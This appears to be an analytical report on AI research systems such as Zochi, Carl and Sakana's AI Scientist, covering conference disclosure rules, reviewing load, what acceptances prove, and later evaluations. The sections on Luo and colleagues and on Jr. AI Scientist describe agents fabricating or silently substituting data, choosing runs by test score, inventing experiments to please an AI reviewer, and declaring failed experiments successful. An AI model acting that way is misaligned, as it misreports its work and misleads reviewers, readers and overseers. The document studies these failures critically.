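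Many of that field's conferences belong to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which also requires authors to disclose AI-generated content. Jonathan Aldrich, who has taken part in ACM's disciplinary process, described the penalties in the same discussion. A student who forgets to acknowledge a harmless use might get a warning. If AI use has compromised a paper's integrity, ACM rejects or retracts the paper, and careless or deliberate offenders can be banned for one to five years. Aldrich said ACM was evaluating software to detect AI use, and a person would have to verify anything it flagged.

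Another participant, Alcides Fonseca, asked whether a paper would be desk-rejected, or trusted less by reviewers, if it openly acknowledged using language models to write the code, analyse the experiments and produce the manuscript. Tempest acknowledges at least as much. If disclosure risks rejection and concealment is hard to detect, authors have a reason to keep quiet, and severe penalties only help if somebody can prove a violation.

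ACL Rolling Review now at least lets reviewers see disclosures of AI use in the acknowledgements. It tells authors to keep these disclosures in the anonymous version and remove only the thanks to people and funders. If Tempest were submitted now, its reviewers would see that an AI system had done the research, although the authors would have to leave out Zochi's name.

Published checklists should also help readers, but they can be terse. In a *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) attached to an ACL 2026 paper, the answers to questions about experiments are ticks and section numbers. A similar answer about AI use would be useful only if the cited section properly described that use.

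### Limits on how much people can submit

Disclosure doesn't reduce the number of papers that need reviewing. Submissions to ARR rose 62%, from 10,518 in its January 2026 cycle to 17,087 in May, while the number of qualified reviewers grew by only 23%. Each paper needs at least three reviews, so the average load rose from about 3.7 to 4.8 reviews per person.

ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) introduced limits that took effect in October. Nobody can submit more than 20 papers per cycle, or more than five as first author. Each paper also needs a qualified reviewer or chair who promises to serve in that cycle and vouches that the paper is ready for consideration at a top conference. This person doesn't have to be an author and can support at most two papers. Papers without a supporter enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity.

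The caps are easy to enforce because ARR now requires every author to have a verified profile, but they probably affect few people. ARR says that 38% of the May submissions offered no reviewer in return, and that most of those authors had submitted only one paper. The supporter requirement matters more. Five employees of an AI company could each submit five sole-author papers and stay under the cap, but they would need 13 qualified people to guarantee reviews for all 25.

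A supporter with two papers may have to write up to ten reviews, so a company would have to do about as much reviewing as its papers received, or more. This partly answers the complaint that Intology and Autoscience got free product testing. The company would still not have to ask reviewers whether they wanted to assess an AI system's work.

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) doesn't blame AI-written papers for the increase in submissions. In June it called the overload a "luxury problem" caused by too many good-faith papers, although by September it was also reporting spam. ARR has followed ICML in discouraging authors from splitting one piece of work into several thin papers, which an AI scientist system could do very cheaply. It also limits authors to one general reply and one reply per review, each of at most 5,000 characters, partly because some had posted long responses that were probably machine-generated.

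Under the ACL policy, reviewers must read the whole paper and can't use AI to write the first draft of a review. This protects the quality of reviews, but it also means authors can use AI to speed up their work far more than reviewers can.

### Invented references and authors' understanding

The rule against invented references is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can check whether a paper exists. While preparing the ACL 2026 proceedings, the programme chairs found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work. Software flagged suspicious references, and senior organisers confirmed each case before rejecting the papers (ACL, 2026). Their authors could resubmit only through the normal process.

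Papers with invented references had gone unpunished for some time. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified nearly 300 of them at ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025. One paper in the same ACL proceedings as Tempest cited an article by "Y. Zhang and Others" with an identification number ending in 12345.

This rule targets carelessness, and it applies equally to references that people make up themselves. An AI scientist system that looks up every reference would comply, but a person who let a chatbot fill in the bibliography might not. The rule also doesn't cover real references cited for the wrong thing, such as the Sakana paper's citation of Goodfellow for the LSTM. Similarly, in the public preprint of Tempest, Zhou and Arel credit Persuasive Adversarial Prompts, one of the attacks they compare with their own, to Geiping and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues introduced that method,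 and Tempest cites them elsewhere. ARR now requires references to support the claims attached to them, but checking this takes someone who knows the literature.

Checking references doesn't show whether the authors understand their own paper. A conference could test that by asking for a video of an author explaining the work, but organisers might not notice if the author was reciting a script written by an AI system. Live questions would be a better test, though asking them about every submission would take a lot of time. Zhou and Arel would probably pass either test, since Intology's staff understood Tempest well enough to defend it in writing.

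### A conference for AI authors

By contrast, Agents4Science, held online on 22 October 2025, required each paper's primary author to be an AI system, and AI systems also reviewed the papers. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) says this was because almost all journals and conferences refuse to credit AI as an author and so encourage researchers to hide or play down what it did. The organisers required authors to disclose AI's role and promised to publish the disclosures, along with the reviewing systems' prompts and reviews. Carl Vondrick, a programme chair of ICLR 2025, was on the advisory board.

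The conference received about 250 submissions and accepted 48. Few of them were fully AI-generated, even though authors had a strong incentive to let the AI do as much as possible. The acceptance rate was similar to that of ACL's main conference, but the submissions and reviewers were too different for the rates to show that the standards were comparable.

Hussein Abbass, an AI researcher at UNSW Canberra, argues that AI doesn't qualify for authorship because it can't be accountable or consent to being an author. ACL's criteria reflect a similar view by requiring authors to approve the final version and answer for it. But a conference can record an AI system's contribution without making the system responsible for anything, either in a one-sentence acknowledgement or in more detail, as on the Agents4Science forms.

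Autoscience planned to propose a workshop at NeurIPS 2025 for papers from autonomous research systems. It is unclear whether that workshop took place. Agents4Science provided much of what Autoscience said it wanted, since everyone involved, including any human reviewers, knew that AI had produced the work.

### Could the companies do the same today?

Intology could probably still submit Tempest to ARR. The policy of Cahill and colleagues still doesn't make clear whether people may submit a paper whose ideas and text both came from a model. But the reviewers would see the disclosure, the checklist would appear with the published paper, and Intology would have to find a qualified supporter or be picked in the lottery. Submitting to ICLR's main conference would be riskier, because Intology would have to argue that Tempest was not purely AI-written while publicly claiming that Zochi had done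 the work independently.

Autoscience could probably still submit Carl's papers to an ICLR workshop, since Sui described the ban as a rule of the main conference. ICLR now expects disclosure, so the company would be unwise to stay silent about Carl again, though individual workshops may set their own terms. If it did, the reviewers would probably learn of Carl's role only if the company announced it, as they did in 2025.

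## What acceptance by reviewers does and does not show

Intology and Autoscience both treat acceptance as evidence that their systems can do research. They infer from acceptance that the paper is good, and from the paper's quality that the system is an able researcher. Either inference can be wrong, because reviewers sometimes accept bad papers, and a poor researcher can occasionally write a good paper, especially by writing many.

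The first step is fairly strong for Tempest, the ACL paper, but much weaker for the workshop papers. The second step is weak for all of them, mainly because the companies haven't disclosed how many drafts their systems produced.

### How selective the venues were

In its ACL announcement, Intology estimates that workshops like those at ICLR 2025 accept 60–70% of submissions. This is probably roughly right, since the workshop that took part in Sakana's experiment accepted about 70%.

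ACL was far more selective. According to ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2025), authors submitted 8,360 different papers over two review cycles. The main conference accepted 1,699 (20.3%), and another 1,392 went into Findings, the companion volume. Authors see their reviews before they decide whether to commit a paper to the conference, and they committed only 5,501, of which the main conference accepted 31%. The 20.3% is the fairer figure for Tempest, because many authors who dropped out presumably did so after bad reviews.

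Intology also says that main conferences, including ICLR, usually accept about 20% of submissions, which is too low for ICLR. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) puts ICLR's annual rates between 30% and 40%, although leaving out withdrawn papers raises its figures. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the NeurIPS main track accepted 24.52% of 21,575 submissions. So Intology is right that ACL is one of the harder conferences to get into.

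The acceptance rate limits how much an acceptance can show, however good the reviewers are. By Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{good})\;P(\text{good})}{P(\text{accepted})} \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{accepted})}$$

Acceptance can multiply the probability that a submission is good by at most one divided by the acceptance rate, because reviewers can't accept more than 100% of the good papers. This limit holds for any definition of "good".

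| Venue | Share accepted | Largest possible increase in the probability that a paper is good |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 workshops (Intology's estimate) | 60–70% | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| ICLR main conference, withdrawn papers excluded | 30–40% | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| NeurIPS 2025 main track | 24.5% | 4.1 times |
| ACL 2025 main conference | 20.3% | 4.9 times |

Suppose a fifth of the submissions to a workshop are good. If the workshop accepts 65% of submissions, at most 31% of the accepted papers can be good, because there aren't enough good ones to fill the programme. If a fifth of ACL's submissions are good, perfect reviewers could fill almost the whole main conference with them. Real reviewers do worse at both, but only an ACL acceptance can be strong evidence that a paper is good. The table probably understates the difference, since researchers tend to send their more finished work to main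 conferences.

### Carl's three papers out of four

Autoscience reported that ICLR workshops accepted three of Carl's first four papers. An average submitter would do as well more often than not. If each paper has a 65% chance, the probability of at least three acceptances out of four is:

$$4 \times 0.65^3 \times 0.35 + 0.65^4 \approx 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56$$

If each paper has a 60% chance of acceptance, the probability that at least three of four are accepted, as Carl's were, is 48%. At 70%, it is 65%. Carl's record is therefore typical of ordinary workshop submissions and doesn't distinguish Carl from the people who submitted the other papers. The Tiny Papers track may have had a different acceptance rate from the workshops as a whole, which would change these numbers somewhat.

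The record is evidence against the view that Carl's papers were hopeless. If each had a one-in-four chance, three or more of the four would have been accepted about 5% of the time. But this calculation treats the four decisions as independent. If the papers were on similar topics, or the same organisers handled several of them, one favourable opinion could have led to more than one acceptance. Sakana's report that Carl's reviewers recommended rejection on average also suggests that a lenient track partly explains the acceptances.

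Four papers are too few to rank the companies. Reviewers accepted only one of Sakana's three submissions, but at a workshop with a 70% acceptance rate, an average submitter of three papers would have at most one accepted about 22% of the time.

### Tempest's score of 4

According to Intology, Tempest's 4 in the meta-review put it in the top 8.2% of submissions. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* explain what the numbers mean. Area chairs are the senior reviewers who write the meta-reviews, and since February 2025 they have used this scale:

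| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Consider for an award |
| 4 | Good enough for the main conference |
| 3 | Good enough for Findings |
| 2 | Revise and resubmit in the next cycle |
| 1 | Don't resubmit |

Half points are for borderline cases. A 4 is thus a clear recommendation for the main conference, but a full point below award level.

This reading assumes that Tempest went through the February 2025 cycle. It probably did, since most ACL papers did, but Intology doesn't say which cycle it was. If Tempest was reviewed in December 2024, its score of 4 came from an older scale with different definitions.

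The "top 8.2%" is plausible but hard to confirm. ARR publishes the distribution of its scores, which *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (Zhu, Yin and Zhang, 2025) uses to study how authors discuss their reviews online. In the February 2025 cycle, 11.4% of submissions had an average reviewer score of 3.5 or more, after rounding to the nearest half point. Intology's claim, however, is about the meta-review score, and neither Intology nor Zhu and colleagues say how many papers had a meta-review score of 4 or higher.

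The acceptance numbers allow a rough check of this percentage. If 8.2% of the 8,360 submissions scored 4 or higher, that would be about 690 papers, or 40% of the number in the main conference. ACL would have had to fill most of its remaining places with papers that scored 3.5 or less, which is plausible if 3.5 means "borderline conference". Even if the percentage is right, it covers every paper that scored 4 or higher, and Tempest could rank anywhere among those several hundred.

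The score is one area chair's judgement, based on the reviews, the discussion and the authors' response, which Intology's staff wrote in this case. The quality of area chairs varies. One of ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), written for its executive committee, lists complaints from authors that some area chairs were junior graduate students with one published paper and no experience of handling manuscripts.

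A high meta-review score didn't guarantee acceptance. Another of ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), from the committee on peer review, describes authors' frustration when the conference rejected high-scoring papers altogether. The conference's chairs also accepted Tempest, which is a small point in its favour.

According to the guidelines, every paper recommended for Findings or the main conference should be sound and reproducible. Main-conference papers should also stand out, for instance by being novel, exciting or likely to have an impact. So ACL's decision means that several people thought Tempest was sound and more interesting than most sound papers. They based that view on reading it, and the guidelines don't require anyone to reproduce a result.

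### Would other reviewers have agreed?

NeurIPS has twice tested how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 the organisers had two committees independently review 166 papers, about a tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on about 26% of them. In 2021 they repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

The disagreement rate is only 23% because it includes all the papers that both committees rejected. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so out of 100 papers, each would accept about 23, and only 11 or 12 of these would be the same. In both years, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated its reviewing with other people.

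The committees' agreement was still well above chance, about a third of the way from random selection to perfect agreement. If both had picked 23% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of the papers, and each would have accepted fewer than a quarter of the other's choices.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, followed up on the papers in 2021. They estimated that half the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. Higher scores went with more citations in later years among the rejected papers, most of which appeared elsewhere, but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewing had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but this conclusion fits what reviewers can do in a few hours. They can usually tell if a paper is confused or trivial,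 but have much more difficulty telling if a competent paper will matter.

Zhu and colleagues also cite the 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS experiments as evidence of considerable randomness in reviewing. No similar two-committee experiment seems to exist for ACL, and the conferences have grown a lot since 2021. That growth didn't necessarily make reviewing more random, because NeurIPS was already several times larger in 2021 than in 2014 and its committees disagreed about as often.

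More recently, *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) asked language models to predict whether ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2025 were accepted, using only the reviewers' scores. The two models tested were right 76% and 81% of the time. They did well on papers that all the reviewers disliked and on papers with high scores, but their accuracy fell to about 50% on borderline papers with conflicting scores. The scores of a borderline paper are therefore not enough to tell whether it was accepted. This doesn't show that the decisions were arbitrary, since the chairs could also read the reviews and the paper.

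Tempest is unlikely to have got into ACL purely by luck. If Intology's percentage is right, the paper scored higher than a typical accepted paper, so a second committee would more likely than not have accepted it too. A different group of reviewers had also already accepted an early version at a workshop.

The experiments also show why the number of submissions matters. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. A company that submitted seven such papers would have a 68% chance of getting at least one accepted, and could then announce it without mentioning the other six. Intology says it submitted only one paper, out of consideration for reviewers. Submitting only one also makes the acceptance considerably better evidence.

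### What reviewers don't see

Reviewers mainly judge the text of a paper. They may get the code, but they don't normally see the runs the authors discarded or how the authors chose which result to report. With human authors, reviewers rely partly on trust that the experiment took place as described.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether AI scientist systems deserve the same trust. Shah is the Carnegie Mellon researcher who has called for conferences to audit research logs. The team studied Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, a system for carrying out people's research ideas. Unlike Carl and Zochi, both are open source, so the researchers could watch every step.

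Luo and colleagues invented a task that the language models could not have seen in training. Each example was a sequence of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" by a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the labels and write a paper about it. The team used variations on this task to look for four kinds of bad practice.

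#### Choosing easy datasets

The team gave the systems 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with random names and in random order, and asked them to choose four. Each dataset came with the best score that earlier methods had supposedly reached, and these scores were higher for the easier datasets.

Difficulty had little effect on which datasets Agent Laboratory chose. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. AI Scientist-v2 favoured easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices. When the researchers removed the earlier scores, this fell to 18%, close to the 20% expected from choosing at random among the five difficulty levels.

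#### Training on the test data

A machine learning method should be tested on examples it didn't see in training. To find out if the systems cheated, the team secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that something was wrong.

Neither AI Scientist-v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data, but AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. According to the logs, it had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory made a similar substitution in two of its 20 runs, citing faster training or prototyping in its logs. Neither of those two papers disclosed the change, and some of the AI Scientist-v2 papers didn't either.

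A reviewer would have had little chance of catching this. The papers reported a high score on a named dataset, and only someone who knew about the flipped labels would have realised the score was impossible.

#### Picking a flattering measure

In this test, the team defined two equally reasonable measures of a method's performance and arranged the data so that one gave a better result than the other. Neither system systematically picked the measure with the better result. The order of the instructions influenced Agent Laboratory's choice, and in all 20 runs where a particular measure came first, it reported only that one. AI Scientist-v2 often reported both, but sometimes used its own measures instead.

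#### Reporting the luckiest result

Both systems try several versions of an experiment and choose one to develop or report. They should base that choice on training and validation results, and use the test data only once, at the end. Otherwise the reported score will be too high, as CS-ReFT's may have been.

Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so the worst candidate had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates.

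| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores strongly influenced which candidate AI Scientist-v2 picked. In almost half of the 200 trials with reversed scores, it picked the candidate that was worst on everything else. Agent Laboratory did this less, but the effect was still clear. Selection by test score is probably the most important of the four findings for judging accepted papers, because every number in such a paper can be real. Someone who reruns the released code may get the same score without learning that the system had chosen it from many.

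#### Finding the flaws from the paper

Finally, the team tested how well an auditor, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these four problems. For each problem, the team assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without, and inserted some flaws by hand where the systems hadn't produced enough.

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
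| Flawed projects detected | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

The auditor did no better than guessing when it had only the paper. It did much better with the logs and code, but still wrongly flagged almost a third of the sound projects.

These numbers don't show how well human reviewers would do. An expert might notice things in a paper that a fairly small 2025 model missed. But if a system invents its data and the paper doesn't disclose it, an expert may find no sign of it in the text.

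It is also unclear how far the findings apply to Zochi and Carl. Luo and colleagues describe both as assistants whose output human experts check before the experiments, before the writing, and at the end. That doesn't match Intology's account of the later version of Zochi, which it says runs without people until the manuscript stage. Both companies say that staff checked the code and results before submission, and Autoscience's staff reran Carl's experiments. Such checks would probably have caught invented data, but they would be less likely to catch a system that had picked its luckiest run, unless the staff also looked at the runs it had rejected.

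If the companies' staff checked the work well, readers can be more confident in the results than peer review alone would justify. But that confidence comes from the staff's checks, and acceptance adds little to it because the reviewers couldn't see what the staff saw.

Reviewers also miss problems that are visible on the page. The workshop reviewers of CS-ReFT accepted an arithmetically impossible parameter count. *HalluCitation Matters* found invented references in under 2% of the more than 17,000 papers it covered, but a reviewer could have caught any of them with a quick search.

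### From one good paper to an able researcher

Even if Tempest is a good paper and Zochi did nearly all the work, we can't judge how good a researcher Zochi is without knowing how many attempts the paper took.

Imagine a system that writes a paper worthy of ACL only once in 20 drafts, and people who can recognise that paper when they see it. If the system writes 20 drafts, the probability that at least one is good enough is:

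$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Suppose a weak system writes many drafts and one is good enough to submit. The people running it can submit that one and put the rest aside. A much better system, whose drafts are good enough half the time, has a 50% chance of producing a paper worth submitting if it writes only one. The weaker system has a slightly higher chance because it writes so many drafts, so an outsider who knows only that a good paper exists can't tell which system wrote it.

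The table gives the probability of at least one good draft for other cases.

| Share of drafts that are good enough | 1 draft | 5 drafts | 20 drafts | 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The calculation assumes that the drafts succeed or fail independently and that the people choosing among them recognise a good one. The chance of an acceptance falls if they often choose wrongly or if reviewers reject the good paper. But Intology's staff are experienced enough to write a successful ACL rebuttal, so they can presumably tell a promising draft from a bad one.

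Twenty drafts would be plausible, since Zochi reportedly needs only days per paper. At the $140 per paper that Clune estimated for Sakana's system, they would cost $2,800, although Zochi may cost more to run.

Intology's announcement doesn't include the number of drafts Zochi wrote. The company says it submitted Tempest because it considered "this particular contribution" valuable enough, which suggests there were others. CS-ReFT, a separate project, was also accepted, so Zochi had at least two successes in a few months, but without the number of failures, they are weak evidence of its success rate.

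A similar problem affects the industry as a whole, because companies have no reason to announce that their papers were rejected. Researchers also report their results selectively. Zhu and colleagues compared the results that authors posted on the discussion sites Zhihu and Reddit with the official figures for ICLR and the ACL conferences. The true acceptance rate averaged 30%, but it was 63% among authors who posted on Zhihu and 57% among those on Reddit. Companies with a product to sell probably report even more selectively. If ten companies had each sent ACL one paper of average quality, there would have been a 90% chance that at least one paper was accepted and its company could claim a first.

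One acceptance is compatible with Zochi having either a low or a high success rate.

#### Human researchers face the same test

Intology could fairly object that if reviewing is too noisy to show that Zochi can do research, it is also too noisy to show that a doctoral student can. Students abandon projects, submit their best work and benefit from luck in reviewing too. Hiring committees still count their conference papers, and nobody asks how many drafts the students discarded.

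To some extent this is right, and people should be more sceptical about students' papers too. Cortes and Lawrence drew this lesson from the NeurIPS experiment and suggested that the field should give less weight to papers at top conferences when assessing individual researchers.

An accepted paper is better evidence of a student's ability than of an AI system's, even if reviewers judge both papers equally well. A student who takes three months to write a full draft would need five years to write 20, so a student with an accepted paper can't have had a very low success rate. A system can write 20 drafts in parallel, so it could have a very low success rate and still get a paper accepted.

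Abilities also tend to come together in people. Someone who can design a new method and write eight convincing pages about it can almost always explain it, notice when a result looks wrong and do simple arithmetic, so one can infer a lot about a student from a single piece of work. An AI system's abilities are more uneven. CS-ReFT, for example, combined a sensible idea and fluent mathematics with a basic arithmetic error. A good paper from such a system shows that it can produce that kind of paper, but is weaker evidence that it can do the rest of a researcher's work.

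The time a person takes to publish a first paper doesn't measure how difficult the paper was, so Intology's comparison with doctoral students is misleading. The company points out that most computer science students take several years to publish at a conference like ACL, but they spend much of that time taking courses and learning the field. A language model's training has largely covered that material before the project starts.

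Intology goes further and says that Zochi published "at the level of the field's top researchers". Both top researchers and many students publish at ACL, and acceptance means meeting a minimum standard that 1,699 papers met that year. Awards would be better evidence of top-level work. ACL gave 39 in 2025, and a meta-review score of 4 is below the level at which an area chair recommends a paper for one.

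Even if the low-success-rate explanation is right, Intology's system would still be impressive. A system that wrote one ACL paper in every 20 attempts in early 2025, at a cost of a few thousand dollars, would have been useful to many research groups, as long as they had people who could pick out the good one. The reviewers' verdict also has a clear advantage over the companies' own descriptions, because the reviewers had no stake in the result. Luo and colleagues write that the acceptances at least show that the normal routes to publication don't automatically exclude AI-generated work.

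More acceptances would quickly strengthen the case. An average submitter has less than a 0.2% chance of getting four ACL papers in a row accepted, so a system that did this would clearly be producing better papers than most. To show that it could do so reliably, its makers would still have to disclose how many drafts it wrote.

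## Stronger tests of AI research ability

A better test than a single acceptance would meet three standards. The testers would disclose every attempt, including failures. Other people could check the result directly, for instance by running the code or verifying a proof, instead of relying on reviewers' impressions. Human researchers would do the same task with the same time and equipment, because a score means little without a comparison.

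Tempest partly meets the second standard, since outsiders can run its benchmark code. But Intology hasn't disclosed how many drafts Zochi wrote, and nobody gave doctoral students the brief "novel jailbreaking methods" to see what they would produce. Researchers have since run tests of other systems that better meet at least one of the three standards, and some of the 2026 results are very strong.

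### An automated reviewer for Sakana's papers

Sakana's researchers built their automated reviewer to compare more papers than people could reasonably review. As Yamada and colleagues describe in *Nature*, a language model writes five reviews of a paper under the NeurIPS guidelines, then reads them as an area chair would and accepts or rejects the paper.

The model was tested on ICLR submissions, whose acceptance decisions are public. One set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which the model might have seen in training along with the decisions. The other set came from 2025, after its training data ended. Balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers, was 69% on the older set and 66% on the newer one, so memorised decisions can't explain much of the result. The committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment also scored 66% when compared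 with each other, but they made the opposite kind of mistake.

| | Accepted papers it would reject | Rejected papers it would accept | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, one committee against the other | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 17% | 45% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 17% | 52% | 66% |

The automated reviewer is lenient. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the 2025 papers in the test, so if the reviewer accepts a paper, the probability that ICLR did too is:

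$$\frac{0.44 \times 0.83}{0.44 \times 0.83 + 0.56 \times 0.52} \approx 0.56$$

A favourable verdict raises the probability only from 44% to 56%. That increase is too small to rely on for any single paper, but the reviewer could still detect a difference between the averages of two groups of papers.

Yamada and colleagues used it to compare papers that The AI Scientist produced with language models released between 2023 and 2025, scoring a few papers for each model. Newer models produced higher-scoring papers, and release date accounted for about half the variation in scores. With the most recent models, the average paper came close to the borderline for a workshop. Scores also rose when the team let the system try more versions of an experiment, up to 30.

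The trend is probably real, since newer models write better code. But the reviewer judges the manuscript, so it can't easily tell better experiments from better writing about them. Trying more versions also gives the system more results to choose from, and Luo and colleagues found that the same system often chose by test score. Some of the improvement from extra computing could therefore be luck. Nobody gave human researchers the same topics and budget, so the scores don't show how The AI Scientist compares with people.

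### Two accounts that counted the failures

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) report in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* that their own system could raise a paper's score by inventing experiments. The system starts with a published paper and its code, and tries to improve the method. While writing up, it revises its draft in response to an AI reviewer. When the reviewer complained that there weren't enough ablations, the system often invented some, and the score went up. Telling it not to make up results didn't solve the problem. Giving it detailed summaries of the real experiments helped more, but the team found that at least two of the three papers it released still described experiments that had never been run.

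The team generated 18 papers, six from each of three published ones, and an author familiar with the original picked the best of each six. DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers, gave the 18 papers an average score of 5.30 out of 10 and the chosen three an average of 5.75. Selecting by score alone would have raised the average further, but the authors rejected some higher-scoring papers because those papers contained more invented numbers and claims.

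DeepReviewer also gave two of Zochi's papers, presumably the workshop ones, an average score of 4.50. This was the highest average among the earlier systems compared, while three papers from Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 averaged 2.75. Outside comparisons of Zochi with its rivals are rare, but people had edited Zochi's papers, and Miyai and colleagues themselves warn against relying on review scores alone.

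For each published paper, they needed about ten ideas to get one that worked. They also cite another system, DeepScientist, whose developers counted 21 real innovations among roughly 5,000 ideas.

Some of the apparent successes were also invalid. One project was about detecting images that belong to none of a model's known categories. Programs in this field usually process familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. The system repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from its batch, so the score depended partly on how the program had sorted the images. This raised the measured performance, but real images don't come already sorted into familiar and unfamiliar. An expert reading the code would spot the error immediately, but a reviewer who had only the paper might miss it. Agents4Science rejected papers from an earlier version of the system, partly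 because the gains were small and the papers compared the new method only with the one it was built on. The team advises against using systems like theirs to prepare real conference submissions.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra of the research group Lossfunk, describes four attempts to take a machine learning project from idea to paper with a set of AI agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper that Agents4Science accepted. The agents fell back on methods familiar from their training, switched to something easier when the planned experiment proved difficult, and lost track of earlier decisions. They also declared success when an experiment had plainly failed. Four projects are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but a reader who saw only the accepted paper would not have known about the other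 three.

### Locus and its human baselines

Intology bases its claims for Locus, the system it announced after Zochi, on a better comparison, which uses human experts' results on a benchmark called RE-Bench. Wijk and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built RE-Bench from seven open-ended machine learning engineering tasks. They collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat METR's own strong solutions in 24%.

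Intology says Locus beat human experts "given the same resources", but also that it works for several days at a time. The experts in METR's data had only eight hours per attempt, so any longer human baseline has to combine separate attempts, such as using the best of eight to represent 64 hours of work. A single expert with 64 hours would probably do better, because they would learn the code only once and could build on their own failures. If Intology used such a baseline, the comparison favoured Locus even though the hours were equal. No outside group appears to have rerun the test.

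Intology advertised that Zochi chose its own research direction, and RE-Bench doesn't test that ability either. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes the objection that such benchmarks require a system to improve a fixed metric and so exclude the choice of hypothesis.

In August 2026 a new version of Locus took first place on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can train other language models. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), it also beat the human baseline when it had huge amounts of computing power. This doesn't show that Locus would beat people who had the same computing power. Autoscience doesn't seem to have published a comparable result for Carl.

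Other systems have done worse on tests of this type. An agent in *ResearchGym* (February 2026) beat the baselines it was given in only one of 15 runs, though models have improved a lot since then.

### Replicating published results

Replication is easier to check than new research because the original result is available for comparison. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed individual results figures from 100 well-known papers and gave AI agents an hour and part of one graphics chip to reproduce each figure. They trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct a much larger coding model. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks based on papers from fields outside its training.

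The larger models sometimes took shortcuts that would be hard to see in a finished paper. One of the original papers tested whether a game-playing agent could reuse skills it had learned by exploring. In its best attempt, Claude wrote the skills by hand, so the plot could look right even though the agent hadn't learned them.

Even here, experts often disagreed about which attempt was better. When two experts ranked the same attempts, they put about 65% of pairs in the same order (an average Kendall's τ of 0.30), compared with 50% expected from guessing. Falck and colleagues had picked tasks on which two AI judges disagreed, so agreement on typical tasks may be higher. The experts didn't attempt the tasks themselves, so it is unclear how well a person would do in an hour.

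### Anthropic's automated researchers

The most thorough of these tests comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs).

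For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, so it couldn't change the explanation afterwards. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

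$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if a method leaves even one benchmark score unimproved. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents succeeded on all ten behaviours. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen, so the gains weren't just luck on the original tests. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

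For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But the two sides weren't working under the same conditions:

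| | Automated researchers | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods scored per behaviour | About 150 | About four |
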